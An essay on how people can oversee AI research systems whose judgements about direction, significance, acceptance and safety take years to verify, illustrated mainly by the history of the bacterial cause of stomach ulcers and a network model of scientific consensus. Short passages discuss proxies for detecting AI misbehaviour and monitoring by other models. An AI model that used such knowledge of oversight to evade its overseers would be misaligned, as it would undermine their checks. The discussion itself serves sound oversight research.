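# Scientific judgements that no quick experiment can verify, and how to oversee AI systems that make them

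## Four judgements that experiments are slow to settle

Researchers have to judge which problem to work on, how much a result matters, whether to believe a new theory, and whether a finding is safe to act on. No quick experiment can verify these judgements. The evidence that would prove a researcher right or wrong may take decades to appear, and sometimes it never does. AI systems that do research now make such judgements too, and the people responsible for these systems have to check the judgements before anyone knows whether they are right.

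Mathematics clearly separates what a machine can check from what it cannot. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the help of AI, and it consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and several separately written checking programs had accepted the proof.

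Such a check still needs a little human work, because someone must confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Experts usually spot such mistakes easily.

No comparable check exists for importance. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) discuss a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem beforehand, so the value of the code had to lie in what mathematicians could do with it, which Avigad and colleagues expect to be very little. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, observes that people who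 proved a difficult theorem usually didn't have to argue separately for its significance, and that this has changed because machines now produce valid proofs at scale.

### What would settle each judgement

Scoring a judgement requires its ground truth, the fact that makes it right or wrong. The verification delay is the time between making the judgement and having evidence good enough to score it. Both vary considerably across the four judgements below, which are listed in roughly the order they arise in a research programme.

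Researchers begin a programme by choosing which question deserves the money and the years. That direction was a good choice if the effort spent on it yielded more than the same effort would have yielded elsewhere. Researchers learn what their own direction yielded when the programme succeeds or fails, but they seldom learn what another would have yielded. Doctors who treated stomach ulcers as a disease of excess acid could not discover from their own results that a search for bacteria would have served them better.

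Journal referees have to judge the significance of a result, and so do students deciding whether to read past the abstract. The ground truth is whether other researchers later build on the result and whether anyone outside the field comes to use it. The first signs may appear within a few years, but the full answer can take longer than a career, and part of the question is not factual.

Of the four judgements, whether to accept a theory has the ground truth that is easiest to state, which is whether the theory is true. Settling that requires decisive evidence, and geologists waited about half a century for it in the case of continental drift.

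The last judgement is whether a finding is safe to act on, for instance by selling a drug or releasing an AI system. The ground truth is the harm that follows if people act, so the evidence comes after the decision. It is also lopsided, because a regulator who approves a harmful drug will eventually see injured patients, while one who rejects a harmless drug may never see evidence of the mistake.

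Choosing a direction is easy to confuse with accepting a theory, because both look like verdicts on a hypothesis. Pursuing a hypothesis means spending effort on it, while accepting it means treating it as true. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who introduced it in 1977. A researcher can sensibly pursue an idea she thinks is probably false, provided the test needs few resources and success would be worth a great deal. If the idea has a one-in-ten chance of working out, the right decision to pursue it ends in failure nine times out of ten, so one failure is almost no evidence of how well she chose. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new research programme cannot have had much success before anyone has developed it, so a track record can't be used to judge the choice either.

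Philosophers have long argued over whether accepting a theory involves believing that it is approximately true, as Lichtenstein (2021) notes in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*. Scientific realists hold that it does, and some of their opponents disagree. The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because on either account researchers who accept a theory largely stop testing it and start building on it, and a mistake then spreads into whatever they build.

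### Why the answer comes late

A long verification delay can have any of five causes:

- The effect is slow. Some mathematical ideas become tools for the whole population only decades or centuries after their discovery, according to a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, which appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.
- The instrument does not exist yet. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015.
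- The test costs too much. Some questions in particle physics need a larger collider than any now running, at a price of many billions; Fischer takes future colliders as a case for asking which experiments deserve pursuit.
- The test is itself dangerous. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it will, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out.
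- The question is partly one of value. Most theorems have no direct practical use, and Braverman holds that their significance comes from the value people assign to them.

Different causes of delay call for different responses. Money can buy a collider, and patience is enough for a slow effect, but neither helps when a test is dangerous. In that case researchers use a proxy, something they can measure now in place of the outcome they cannot observe. For example, to estimate whether an advanced AI system would behave badly, they question it in honesty tests, study smaller models that they have deliberately made to misbehave, or look for warning signs in the system's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer from the proxy about the actual outcome, and that judgement also takes a long time to verify.

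Waiting won't produce a measurement that settles a question of value, though later opinions may be better informed. Proxies can fail here too. In the declaration that Tao published, the medallists describe solving famous problems as a proxy for understanding, the real aim of mathematics. The proxy worked while solutions reliably came with new insight. The medallists fear that mass-producing solutions will damage the understanding that solutions once indicated.

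### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A judgement may lack an agreed criterion as well as quick evidence, so an overseer who waited for the evidence would still not know what to look for. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, based on how clear the criteria for success are. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

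People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people have no trouble supervising that task. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. When ten reviewers make unrelated mistakes, some are too generous and others too harsh, so their average score is usually more accurate than most of the individual scores. Averaging does not remove an error that comes from an assumption they all share, and neither does adding an eleventh reviewer with the same training. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as hard to supervise, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing.

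Some questions have a clear criterion but take years to answer, such as whether a drug raises the rate of heart attacks over twenty years. Judgements of acceptance and safety tend to be of this kind. The eventual facts are often clear enough, although whether today's evidence suffices is a fuzzy question. Judgements of direction and significance are harder to check, because experts can disagree about what would count as success even after the results are in.

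### What delay does to the judge

Late answers also make it harder for people to improve their judgement, because they learn by finding out how their earlier judgements turned out. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when to trust a professional's intuition. They came from opposing camps. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often act well on the first option that comes to mind, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Yet they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The person judging must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

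Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. Experts who forecast political events many years ahead do not meet the first condition. In a fifteen-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Scientists get little feedback on their choice of research direction, and it comes slowly, whatever one thinks about the regularity of science. A biologist may run a thousand assays and see the result of each within days. If a research programme takes ten years to prove its worth, the same biologist will see perhaps four outcomes in a working life, each also affected by luck and funding. Kahneman and Klein call the resulting uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule in most professions.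 Success at the quick tasks also increases confidence about the slow ones. They argue that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in any case, because it often depends much more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is.

Prompt feedback can also mislead. They borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected and his hunches kept coming true. A reviewer of grant proposals has a milder version of this problem, because most of the work she turns down is never done and so produces no results that could prove her wrong.

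Replacing the expert with a formula is of limited help in fields with long delays. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But building a formula requires a measurable criterion and a body of similar past cases, and fields with long delays are short of both. An AI system that learns to judge research from past outcomes needs much the same material.

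All this concerns intuition, but scientists also calculate and argue, and a committee that deliberates for months is not relying on hunches alone. Even so, its members eventually have to make judgements without a rule, such as how to weigh a promising method against an unlikely hypothesis. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results when no rule gives the answer. It is hard to see how anyone acquires this skill, or shows that they have it, without some record of being right.

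### AI scientists and the people who oversee them

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several stages of research itself, such as proposing ideas, running experiments and drawing conclusions. In late 2026 these systems are mostly language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, that act as agents, meaning they write code, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. One set of these systems produced the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to Bowkis and colleagues, agents in AI safety research already work to improve models' scores on safety measures, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour, while humans set the targets and put the evidence together. Agents make more of the judgements than this division of labour first suggests. For example, an agent that probes a model for faults decides which faults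 to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

Overseeing such a system means checking its work and using the results to correct or train it, which requires a score. In training, the developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Scores over many tasks also indicate how far to trust the system with the next one. A proof checker gives a nearly exact score that the model can learn from at once, but the only score available for a choice of research direction is usually somebody's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can judge research proposals, states that human judgement has to serve as ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. A model trained on such judgements learns to agree with its reviewers, including where they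 are wrong.

There is a good case that science is nonetheless easier to oversee than open-ended fields such as philosophy or political strategy. The result of an experiment doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. False hypotheses eventually make false predictions, and a mistake that one experiment misses tends to show up in the next. Even Bowkis and colleagues, who warn of undetected errors in AI-run safety research, accept much of this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, the supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence for it. The Michelson-Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up, and physics went on to develop quantum mechanics and general relativity. On this view, an overseer can tolerate an AI scientist's poor judgement for a while, because further experiments will correct it. Bowkis and colleagues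 think this correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are not, as in psychology.

The four judgements test how widely that argument applies. Experiments correct only the hypotheses that somebody chooses to test, so a bad choice of research direction can mean that the experiments that would expose it are never run. Belief in the aether lasted some eighteen years after the Michelson–Morley experiment and did little harm, but a wrong verdict on the safety of a drug or an AI system does harm before the evidence arrives to correct it. And no experiment determines how much a theorem matters. An overseer therefore needs to know which of an AI scientist's judgements can be scored early, what to score them against in place of the final answer, and how much to let the system do while the other judgements remain unsettled.

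## Choosing a research direction: the bacterial cause of ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the mid-twentieth century, perhaps one person in ten in developed countries had ulcers, according to PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1*. About a tenth of those patients had surgery, and ulcers killed around 5 people in every 100,000 a year. Infection with a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most of these ulcers, and antibiotics could have cured them. Microscopists had seen bacteria in ulcerated stomachs as early as 1875, but gastroenterologists, the doctors who specialise in the gut, accepted this explanation only in the 1990s. For much of the time in between, hardly anyone worked on the bacteria, so the ulcer case is mainly about how scientists choose which ideas to pursue.

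### The wrong germs

The first sightings came when bacteriology was young and successful, and looking for the germ behind a disease was an obvious step. To show that a germ caused a disease, bacteriologists followed rules named after Robert Koch, which required them to find the organism in the diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and produce the disease with the culture. Stomachs contained several kinds of bacteria, and nobody knew which of them, if any, to suspect.

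*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes two early attempts to link ulcers to bacteria. In 1907 and 1908 a researcher named Turck linked them to *Bacillus coli*, a common gut bacterium, but others failed to reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then proposed, in work that became well known, that streptococci caused ulcers. He thought the bacteria lived in infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses and reached the stomach through the blood, so he advised surgeons to remove the infected sites. Later researchers who used his technique could not reproduce his results. Critics added that no surgeon could remove every infected site without endangering the patient, and that many people with infected teeth were healthy. By 1940 Rosenow's theory had few defenders.

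These failures were good evidence against *Bacillus coli* and streptococci, but much weaker evidence against the idea that some bacterium causes ulcers, since Rosenow had been looking in the mouth for a germ that lives in the stomach. A researcher choosing a project in 1940 would still have seen a line of work with two failed candidates and no safe treatment.

### Acid, surgery and stress

The competing line of research had a slogan, Karl Schwarz's "no acid, no ulcer" from 1910, and treatments that worked. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy for ulcers, an operation that cuts the vagus nerve, which stimulates the stomach to secrete acid. It remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. By then drugs could do much the same. The physician Kimball Atwood writes on the blog Science-Based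 Medicine that more than 90% of ulcers healed when doctors neutralised or suppressed the acid, compared with about 30% with a placebo.

The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. Doctors knew this and prescribed the drugs again. They soon saw whether a treatment healed an ulcer, and it usually did, but they got almost no feedback on what had caused it.

Psychological theories drew attention further away from germs. In 1934 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander traced ulcers to suppressed wishes, such as a wish to be fed. Three years later two British doctors, Davies and Wilson, described an "ulcer type" of person, with a long thin face, an angular jaw and an air of apprehension. During the Second World War ulcers became so common among soldiers that British practitioners spoke of a "war ulcer". The pattern did not fit the stress theory well, because on the Eastern Front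 men in the supply lines developed ulcers more often than those fighting. The theory still gained support, and Radomski and colleagues quote the epidemiologist George Davey Smith's view that belief in stress kept people from building on the bacterial work. As late as 1995, 90% of Americans blamed stress and worry for ulcers.

By 1950 many specialists thought that ulcers had several causes acting together. Two of them, Sullivan and McKell, expressed this as the sum of the harmful factors divided by the patient's resistance. They considered acid essential and included personality, emotional shocks and heredity in the sum, but not bacteria.

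### A large search with an unsuitable stain

In 1940 Freedberg and Barron came close to the answer in a small study, where they reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of patients with ulcers. Bacteria are hard to see under a microscope without a stain, and Freedberg and Barron stressed that these needed one containing silver. They found no evidence that the bacteria caused disease. Hardly anyone followed up the study, and Freedberg turned to cardiology after his chief told him to stick to it.

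In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a far larger study. He examined 1,180 subjects, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with stomach or bowel complaints, and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. He concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. Palmer had used haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that show the structure of tissue very well but spiral bacteria badly. He cited Freedberg and Barron's paper, which contained the warning about these dyes.

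A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have detected what it was looking for. Palmer could have checked this by testing his stain on tissue already known to contain spiral bacteria. Without such a check, his large sample added little, because the stain had the same limitation on every slide.

### Warren and Marshall

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample. He was not investigating ulcers. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, calls the discovery serendipitous because Warren happened to be using enough magnification during routine work. Warren then asked for a silver stain, which he knew from looking for the spiral bacteria that cause syphilis, and saw large numbers of bacteria in the sample. Doctors had taken the samples from living patients with a fibre-optic endoscope, a flexible tube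 for looking into the stomach and pinching off a piece of its lining. These endoscopes entered clinical use in the 1960s and became standard in the 1970s.

Over the next two years Warren kept finding the bacteria, usually in patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. In 1981 his hospital's chief of gastroenterology suggested that Barry Marshall, a trainee on a six-month assignment, help Warren find out whether the bacteria mattered medically. After a pilot with 20 patients, the two collected samples in 1982 from 100 people already booked for endoscopy. Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997) reports that, as a precaution, separate departments coded the questionnaires, the endoscopy reports and the microbiology, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had everything. Only patients with gastritis had the bacteria, and all 13 patients with duodenal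 ulcers had them.

Growing the organism was harder. Laboratory staff threw away each of the first 34 cultures when nothing had appeared within 48 hours. The 35th sat untouched over a long Easter holiday, and after five days small transparent colonies were visible.

In 1983 the Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's paper for its meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submitted. Martin Blaser, a specialist in infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak that year and thought he was a madman. Marshall's manner also made it harder to win over his critics. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and had called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

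The sceptics had a point, because the 1982 study could not show whether the bacteria had caused the damage or had moved into stomachs that something else had damaged. To satisfy the last of Koch's rules, Marshall needed to infect a healthy stomach, and his attempts with pigs had failed. According to the Lasker Foundation, in July 1984 he drank the contents of two culture dishes in beef broth. He was vomiting within about a week, and samples showed gastritis and the bacteria. But he recovered before an ulcer could form, so the experiment linked the organism to gastritis in one man and did not show whether it caused ulcers.

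### Trials that removed the bacteria

The opposite kind of experiment, in which doctors removed the bacteria and waited to see whether the ulcers returned, persuaded most specialists. Between 1985 and 1987, Marshall, Warren and their colleagues treated 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to one of two ulcer medicines: cimetidine, which suppresses acid, or bismuth, which harms bacteria. They also gave each patient either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo, making four groups. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best against the infection, clearing it in 20 of 27 patients.

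After ten weeks, the ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients in whom the doctors could no longer find the bacteria, compared with 61% of the others. Within twelve months, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those who were not.

These percentages compare patients whose infection had cleared with patients whose infection had not, and the patients were not randomly assigned to those groups. Patients whose infection clears may differ in other ways, such as taking their pills more faithfully. Peterson also raised a problem with bismuth in 1991. It darkens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking, and it might help the stomach lining in some way unrelated to bacteria.

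Later trials dealt with much of this. David Graham and colleagues in Houston gave patients the acid drug ranitidine, either alone or with bismuth and two antibiotics. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone still had the infection when treatment ended, and ulcers recurred in 95% of them over two years. In 1993 an Austrian team compared ranitidine alone with ranitidine plus two antibiotics, without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of the first group and 2% of the second. Since only the antibiotics differed between the two treatments, they were the likely explanation.

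In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference on the question. Its fourteen panel members, chosen because none had publicly taken a side, heard from 22 researchers for and against. The panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection and cited the drop in relapses as its strongest evidence. A critic objected the following year that nobody had produced an ulcer by giving someone the bacteria, as Koch's rules required. Thagard replies that doctors accept bacterial causes for leprosy and typhoid without that proof, and that removing a suspected cause is as much an experiment as introducing it.

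Warren and Marshall received the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, Scientific American reported in *Medicine and Physiology Nobel Awarded to H. pylori Researchers*. The benefit to patients lasted. Doctors in Tartu, Estonia, followed 108 ulcer patients for five years after a week of treatment with antibiotics and an acid suppressant. *The diagnostic value of endoscopy and Helicobacter pylori tests* reports that 11 of them relapsed.

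The specialists of 1950 who believed in several causes were partly right. The review *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration* puts the infection rate among duodenal ulcer patients at 90 to 100%. But the infection is common, and fewer than one person in ten ever gets such an ulcer. Smoking, heredity and acid all affect who gets one. Aspirin and similar painkillers cause about a third of gastric ulcers, which form in the stomach itself.

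### Whether Palmer's study ended the search

Most histories of the episode blame Palmer. They say the acid and bacterial hypotheses competed on fairly even terms until 1954, when Palmer, an eminent researcher, published a flawed study that led everyone to abandon the bacterial hypothesis. One history, which Marshall co-wrote, says Palmer "established the dogma that bacteria could not live in the human stomach". The story comes largely from Warren and Marshall themselves, and philosophers of science have used it as an example of reasonable individuals together producing a bad result.

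Radomski and colleagues noticed that nobody had checked whether the bacterial theory still had any supporters to lose. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical literature, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 filed under the causes of peptic ulcer. The search found 184 papers. They obtained 163, discarded one that was misfiled, and converted the other 162 into searchable text. They then searched the text for "bacter" and "spiroch" (for spirochaete, a kind of spiral bacterium) and read the passage around each match to see whether it concerned the cause of ulcers.

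Four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Only one, from 1946, discussed the idea in any detail, and the other three listed bacteria among several candidates. "Acid" appeared in 145 papers. On average, "bacter" occurred 0.41 times per paper and "acid" 14.58 times.

A broader search of PubMed gave a similar result. It found 10 papers from 1943 to 1953 that mentioned both peptic ulcer and bacteria, most of them about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. It found 13 from 1954 to 1964. If Palmer had shut down an active field, the number should have fallen, but counts this small are only weak evidence.

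The method has limits. It covers only work in English, and 132 of the 184 papers came from the United States. Software rather than people had indexed 80 of the 186 original hits, so some relevant papers may never have received the right label. A search for two strings can also miss papers that mention only "infection" or "streptococci". Radomski and colleagues wanted to count citations of Palmer's paper too, but citation records for the 1950s and 1960s are too incomplete. They did not examine grant applications, which might reveal researchers who wanted to work on bacteria but could not get funding.

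None of these gaps seems large enough to hide a thriving research programme. The search found four papers on the bacterial side and 145 on the other, so even if it missed most of the bacterial papers, they would still be a small minority. The study cannot establish when the decline happened, because it covers no papers from before 1943. The bacterial hypothesis may have faded slowly from the 1890s, collapsed along with Rosenow's theory, or never had much of a following. Palmer's study probably reassured people who had already stopped looking for bacteria.

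### Whether the hypothesis deserved pursuit

Researchers may abandon a line of work because it is no longer promising, or for some worse reason. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, and they try to use only what researchers could have known then. They apply two tests adapted from the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

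The first is whether supporters could answer the objections. They could have answered Palmer by citing Freedberg and Barron on the silver stain, which laboratories already used routinely for syphilis. A common objection was that nothing could live in stomach acid, but a 1925 paper had pointed out that some bacteria resist acid better than others. (*H. pylori* burrows under the stomach's mucus and makes ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.) The most serious objection was that acid-lowering treatment worked. Supporters could have replied that a treatment can heal a sore without removing its cause, as the relapses suggested.

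The second test is whether the hypothesis gave researchers anything to do next, and it did. They could have repeated Palmer's search with a silver stain or tried antibiotics on ulcer patients. In the late 1950s, Belgian researchers gave patients an antibiotic and found that it changed the amount of ammonia in their stomachs, which suggested that bacteria were making it.

Šešelja's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, sets out a fuller list of criteria, which she also applies to continental drift. All of them concern what a young theory might become, since by the standards for accepting a theory it would fail:

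- Potential explanatory power: the theory promises to explain things that matter. Infection offered an explanation of why ulcers return when treatment stops.
- Potential inferential density: its claims link up with one another and with neighbouring fields. The ulcer hypothesis could draw on everything bacteriologists knew about other infections.
- Potential consistency: there is some prospect of removing its conflicts with observations and with accepted theories. Here the hypothesis was weakest, because of Palmer's slides and the acid.
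- Programmatic character: it comes with problems to work on and methods for attacking them.

Šešelja also argues that a field should keep developing such theories even when it already has a good one, because accepted theories sometimes collapse and a field with no developed alternative then has nothing to replace them.

These criteria involve judgement, and someone who knows that the bacterial hypothesis turned out to be right will tend to score it generously. The criteria also set a low bar, since a hypothesis can deserve the attention of two or three laboratories without deserving that of the whole field. The problem was that nearly all gastroenterologists in 1955 studied acid, though the argument doesn't show that any particular one of them was unreasonable to do so.

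### How sharing results can lock a group in

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a computer model in 2010 to examine how that can happen, with ulcers as his main illustration. It contains a group of scientists and two methods, each with a fixed success rate that nobody knows. A scientist's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures, and her estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β). Each round has three steps:

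1. Every scientist uses the method she currently rates higher. She never tries the other one just to learn about it.
2. She makes *n* attempts and gets *s* successes.
3. She adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β for that method, and does the same with the results of each colleague she is in contact with.

Zollman ran 10,000 rounds and then checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

Suppose, for example, that treating bacteria cures 60% of patients and lowering acid cures 50%. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all begin with α = 2 and β = 2 for acid, which gives an estimate of 0.50. Ana and Carla are hopeful about bacteria (α = 3, β = 2), while Ben and Dev are doubtful (α = 2, β = 3). Each treats ten patients. Ben and Dev lower acid and cure five each. Ana and Carla treat bacteria. Carla cures six, but Ana is unlucky and cures three. With a 60% cure rate, three or fewer of ten patients are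 cured about once in eighteen tries.

In one version of the group everyone sees every result. In the other the four form a ring in the order given, and each sees only the results of the two people next to her, so Ana and Carla never hear from each other. Their estimates for treating bacteria are then as follows:

| Scientist | Before round 1 | After round 1, all results shared | After round 1, ring |
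|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Dev | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Everyone's estimate for acid is still 0.50. With full sharing, Carla counts Ana's bad result along with her own, so her estimate for bacteria is (3 + 9)/(5 + 20) = 0.48, and all four choose acid in round two. After that nobody collects evidence about bacteria, so those estimates don't change. The group keeps using the worse method unless a bad run pulls the estimate for acid below 0.48.

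In the ring, Carla continues with her treatment. If she keeps curing six in ten patients while the acid treatment cures five in ten, Ben and Dev see her results and switch to her treatment after the third round. Ana sees their results and switches back to it after the fourth.

Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, a difference so small that misleading results are common even with 1,000 attempts per round. Groups connected in a ring found the better method most often, and groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else found it least often. When he tested every possible network of up to six scientists, the more densely connected ones did worse on average.

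Stubbornness can give the same protection as poor communication. When Zollman gave the scientists very large starting values of α and β, one bad round hardly changed their beliefs, and full sharing became the best arrangement. But when stubborn scientists shared little, groups often still disagreed at the end. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, stress that whatever keeps scientists pursuing several approaches can also delay agreement on a good one.

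For Zollman, Palmer's study was the real-world counterpart of Ana's bad round. Radomski and colleagues reply that a historical example of Zollman's mechanism must meet two conditions: the community pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it, and it did so mainly because a misleading result spread widely. According to their text analysis, this case fails the second condition because the community dropped the hypothesis before Palmer's result. They doubt that another example would be easy to find, because widely read mistakes also attract critics and usually lead to controversy rather than to a hypothesis being quietly dropped.

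Šešelja and Straßer go further and suggest that ulcer researchers shared too little information. A 1940 paper had warned about the stain, and if more readers had known of it, they might have caught Palmer's error. The scientists in Zollman's model could not have caught it, because they exchange numbers and accept each one. They cannot examine how a colleague got a result and decide to disregard it.

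The proof that sharing can hurt a group still holds under the model's assumptions. The model may even fit an earlier stage of ulcer research, when the failed attempts to confirm Rosenow's work became known, but nobody has counted the papers from those years. No good historical case now supports advising a real research community to share less.

### Whether the delay of the 1980s was reasonable

*The Lancet* published the full report of the 1982 study in 1984, and the American panel made its recommendation ten years later. Atwood disagrees with popular accounts that treat this delay as a scandal. Doctors already had a treatment that healed nine ulcers in ten, and antibiotics were not a usable alternative until somebody had identified the organism. Bacteria differ in which drugs kill them, the drugs have side effects, and *H. pylori* usually needs several at once. Atwood also doubts that anyone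 could have identified it much earlier. A safe way to take stomach samples from living patients became widely available only in the late 1970s, and researchers first grew a bacterium of this family, from mice, in 1968.

Thagard reaches a similar conclusion by considering what gastroenterologists already believed in 1983. The new hypothesis contradicted two well-supported beliefs, that the stomach is too acidic for bacteria to live in and that excess acid causes ulcers. The evidence for it was a correlation in one hospital. Thagard writes that the evidence was still meagre in the mid-1980s, and that even interested specialists resented conference talks that claimed more than anyone had shown. Trials that count relapses over one or two years take time to organise and run. Early results appeared in 1987 and 1988, and more convincing ones in 1992 and 1993. The panel met soon after.

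This is a good defence of the people who did not accept the hypothesis. To their credit, many of them also investigated it. Blaser, who had thought it preposterous, became a leading researcher on the bacterium. The epidemiologist David Forman called the idea crazy but thought it worth trying to refute, and he ended up confirming much of it.

But this defence does not apply to the 1950s. Freedberg and Barron had stomach tissue in 1940, and Palmer had it from more than a thousand people. Staining it with silver required neither a modern endoscope nor a living culture. Atwood is right that nobody in 1955 had grounds to give antibiotics to every ulcer patient. But the threshold for treating patients is separate from the threshold for re-examining slides, because treatment can harm patients, as gastric freezing for ulcers did in the 1960s, while re-examining slides would have put none at risk.

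The case of John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, shows the difference between the two thresholds. From 1958 he treated ulcer patients with a mixture of antibiotics, and by his own count he eventually treated 30,000. In 1967 he asked the health ministry to arrange a comparison of 100 patients in a state hospital, half on his mixture and half on the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand why officials would not approve his medicine, but not why they would not test it. They refused, and the following year a disciplinary committee fined him.

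His treatment was probably effective, given what doctors now know, but at the time he was hard to tell from a quack. He relied on patients' testimonials, had patented his own pill, and could not say which organism he was killing. Atwood compares him with a promoter of an unproven treatment who also had testimonials and asked for a trial. Officials cannot run a trial for everyone who asks, so they need some cheaper way of deciding who gets one.

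### What to record when a line is dropped

Historians learned only from a word search that researchers had given up on the bacterial hypothesis before 1954. They still cannot date the decision, and there probably was none, since people moved to other topics one at a time. Somebody who allocates effort deliberately, such as a funder, a laboratory head or the overseer of an AI scientist, can do better by recording the objection that ended the work and a cheap test that would reopen it.

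Writing down the objection makes it easier to see how far it reaches. For ulcers the entries might have looked like this:

| Objection | What it left open | What would reopen the question | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could confirm that streptococci cause ulcers | Every other kind of bacterium | A different organism in ulcer patients' stomachs | 1940, when Freedberg and Barron reported one |
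| Palmer found no bacteria in 1,180 subjects | Bacteria that his stain shows badly | Silver stain on a few dozen of his samples | 1954 |
| Lowering acid heals ulcers | What causes them | Relapse rates with and without an antibiotic | The 1950s |

The second test would have taken a technician perhaps a few days. The third needed patients and a year or more of follow-up, so it made sense only after the second had come out positive. Ordering the tests by cost also helps in assessing someone like Lykoudis, because officials who would not pay for a hospital trial could have asked a pathologist to stain samples from ten of his untreated patients.

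A record of this kind needs something to prompt people to reread it. A set date would do, but a new instrument or technique is a better prompt, since many objections rest on what older tools could not detect. Endoscopes made stomach samples routine in the 1970s, so that was a good time to look again. Steer and Colin-Jones reported bacteria alongside gastric ulcers in 1975, but they mistook them for a known species and could not grow them. Warren was not following up their report when he found the bacteria by accident four years later.

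We can't estimate from the ulcer case how often such a test would be useful, because most dropped ideas deserve to stay dropped and historians seldom write about those. That is a reason to spend little time and money on each test. Objections that can't be tested this easily should also be recorded, so that later readers know the line of research ended for lack of a method, not because somebody had shown it to be wrong.

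## How well AI systems choose research directions

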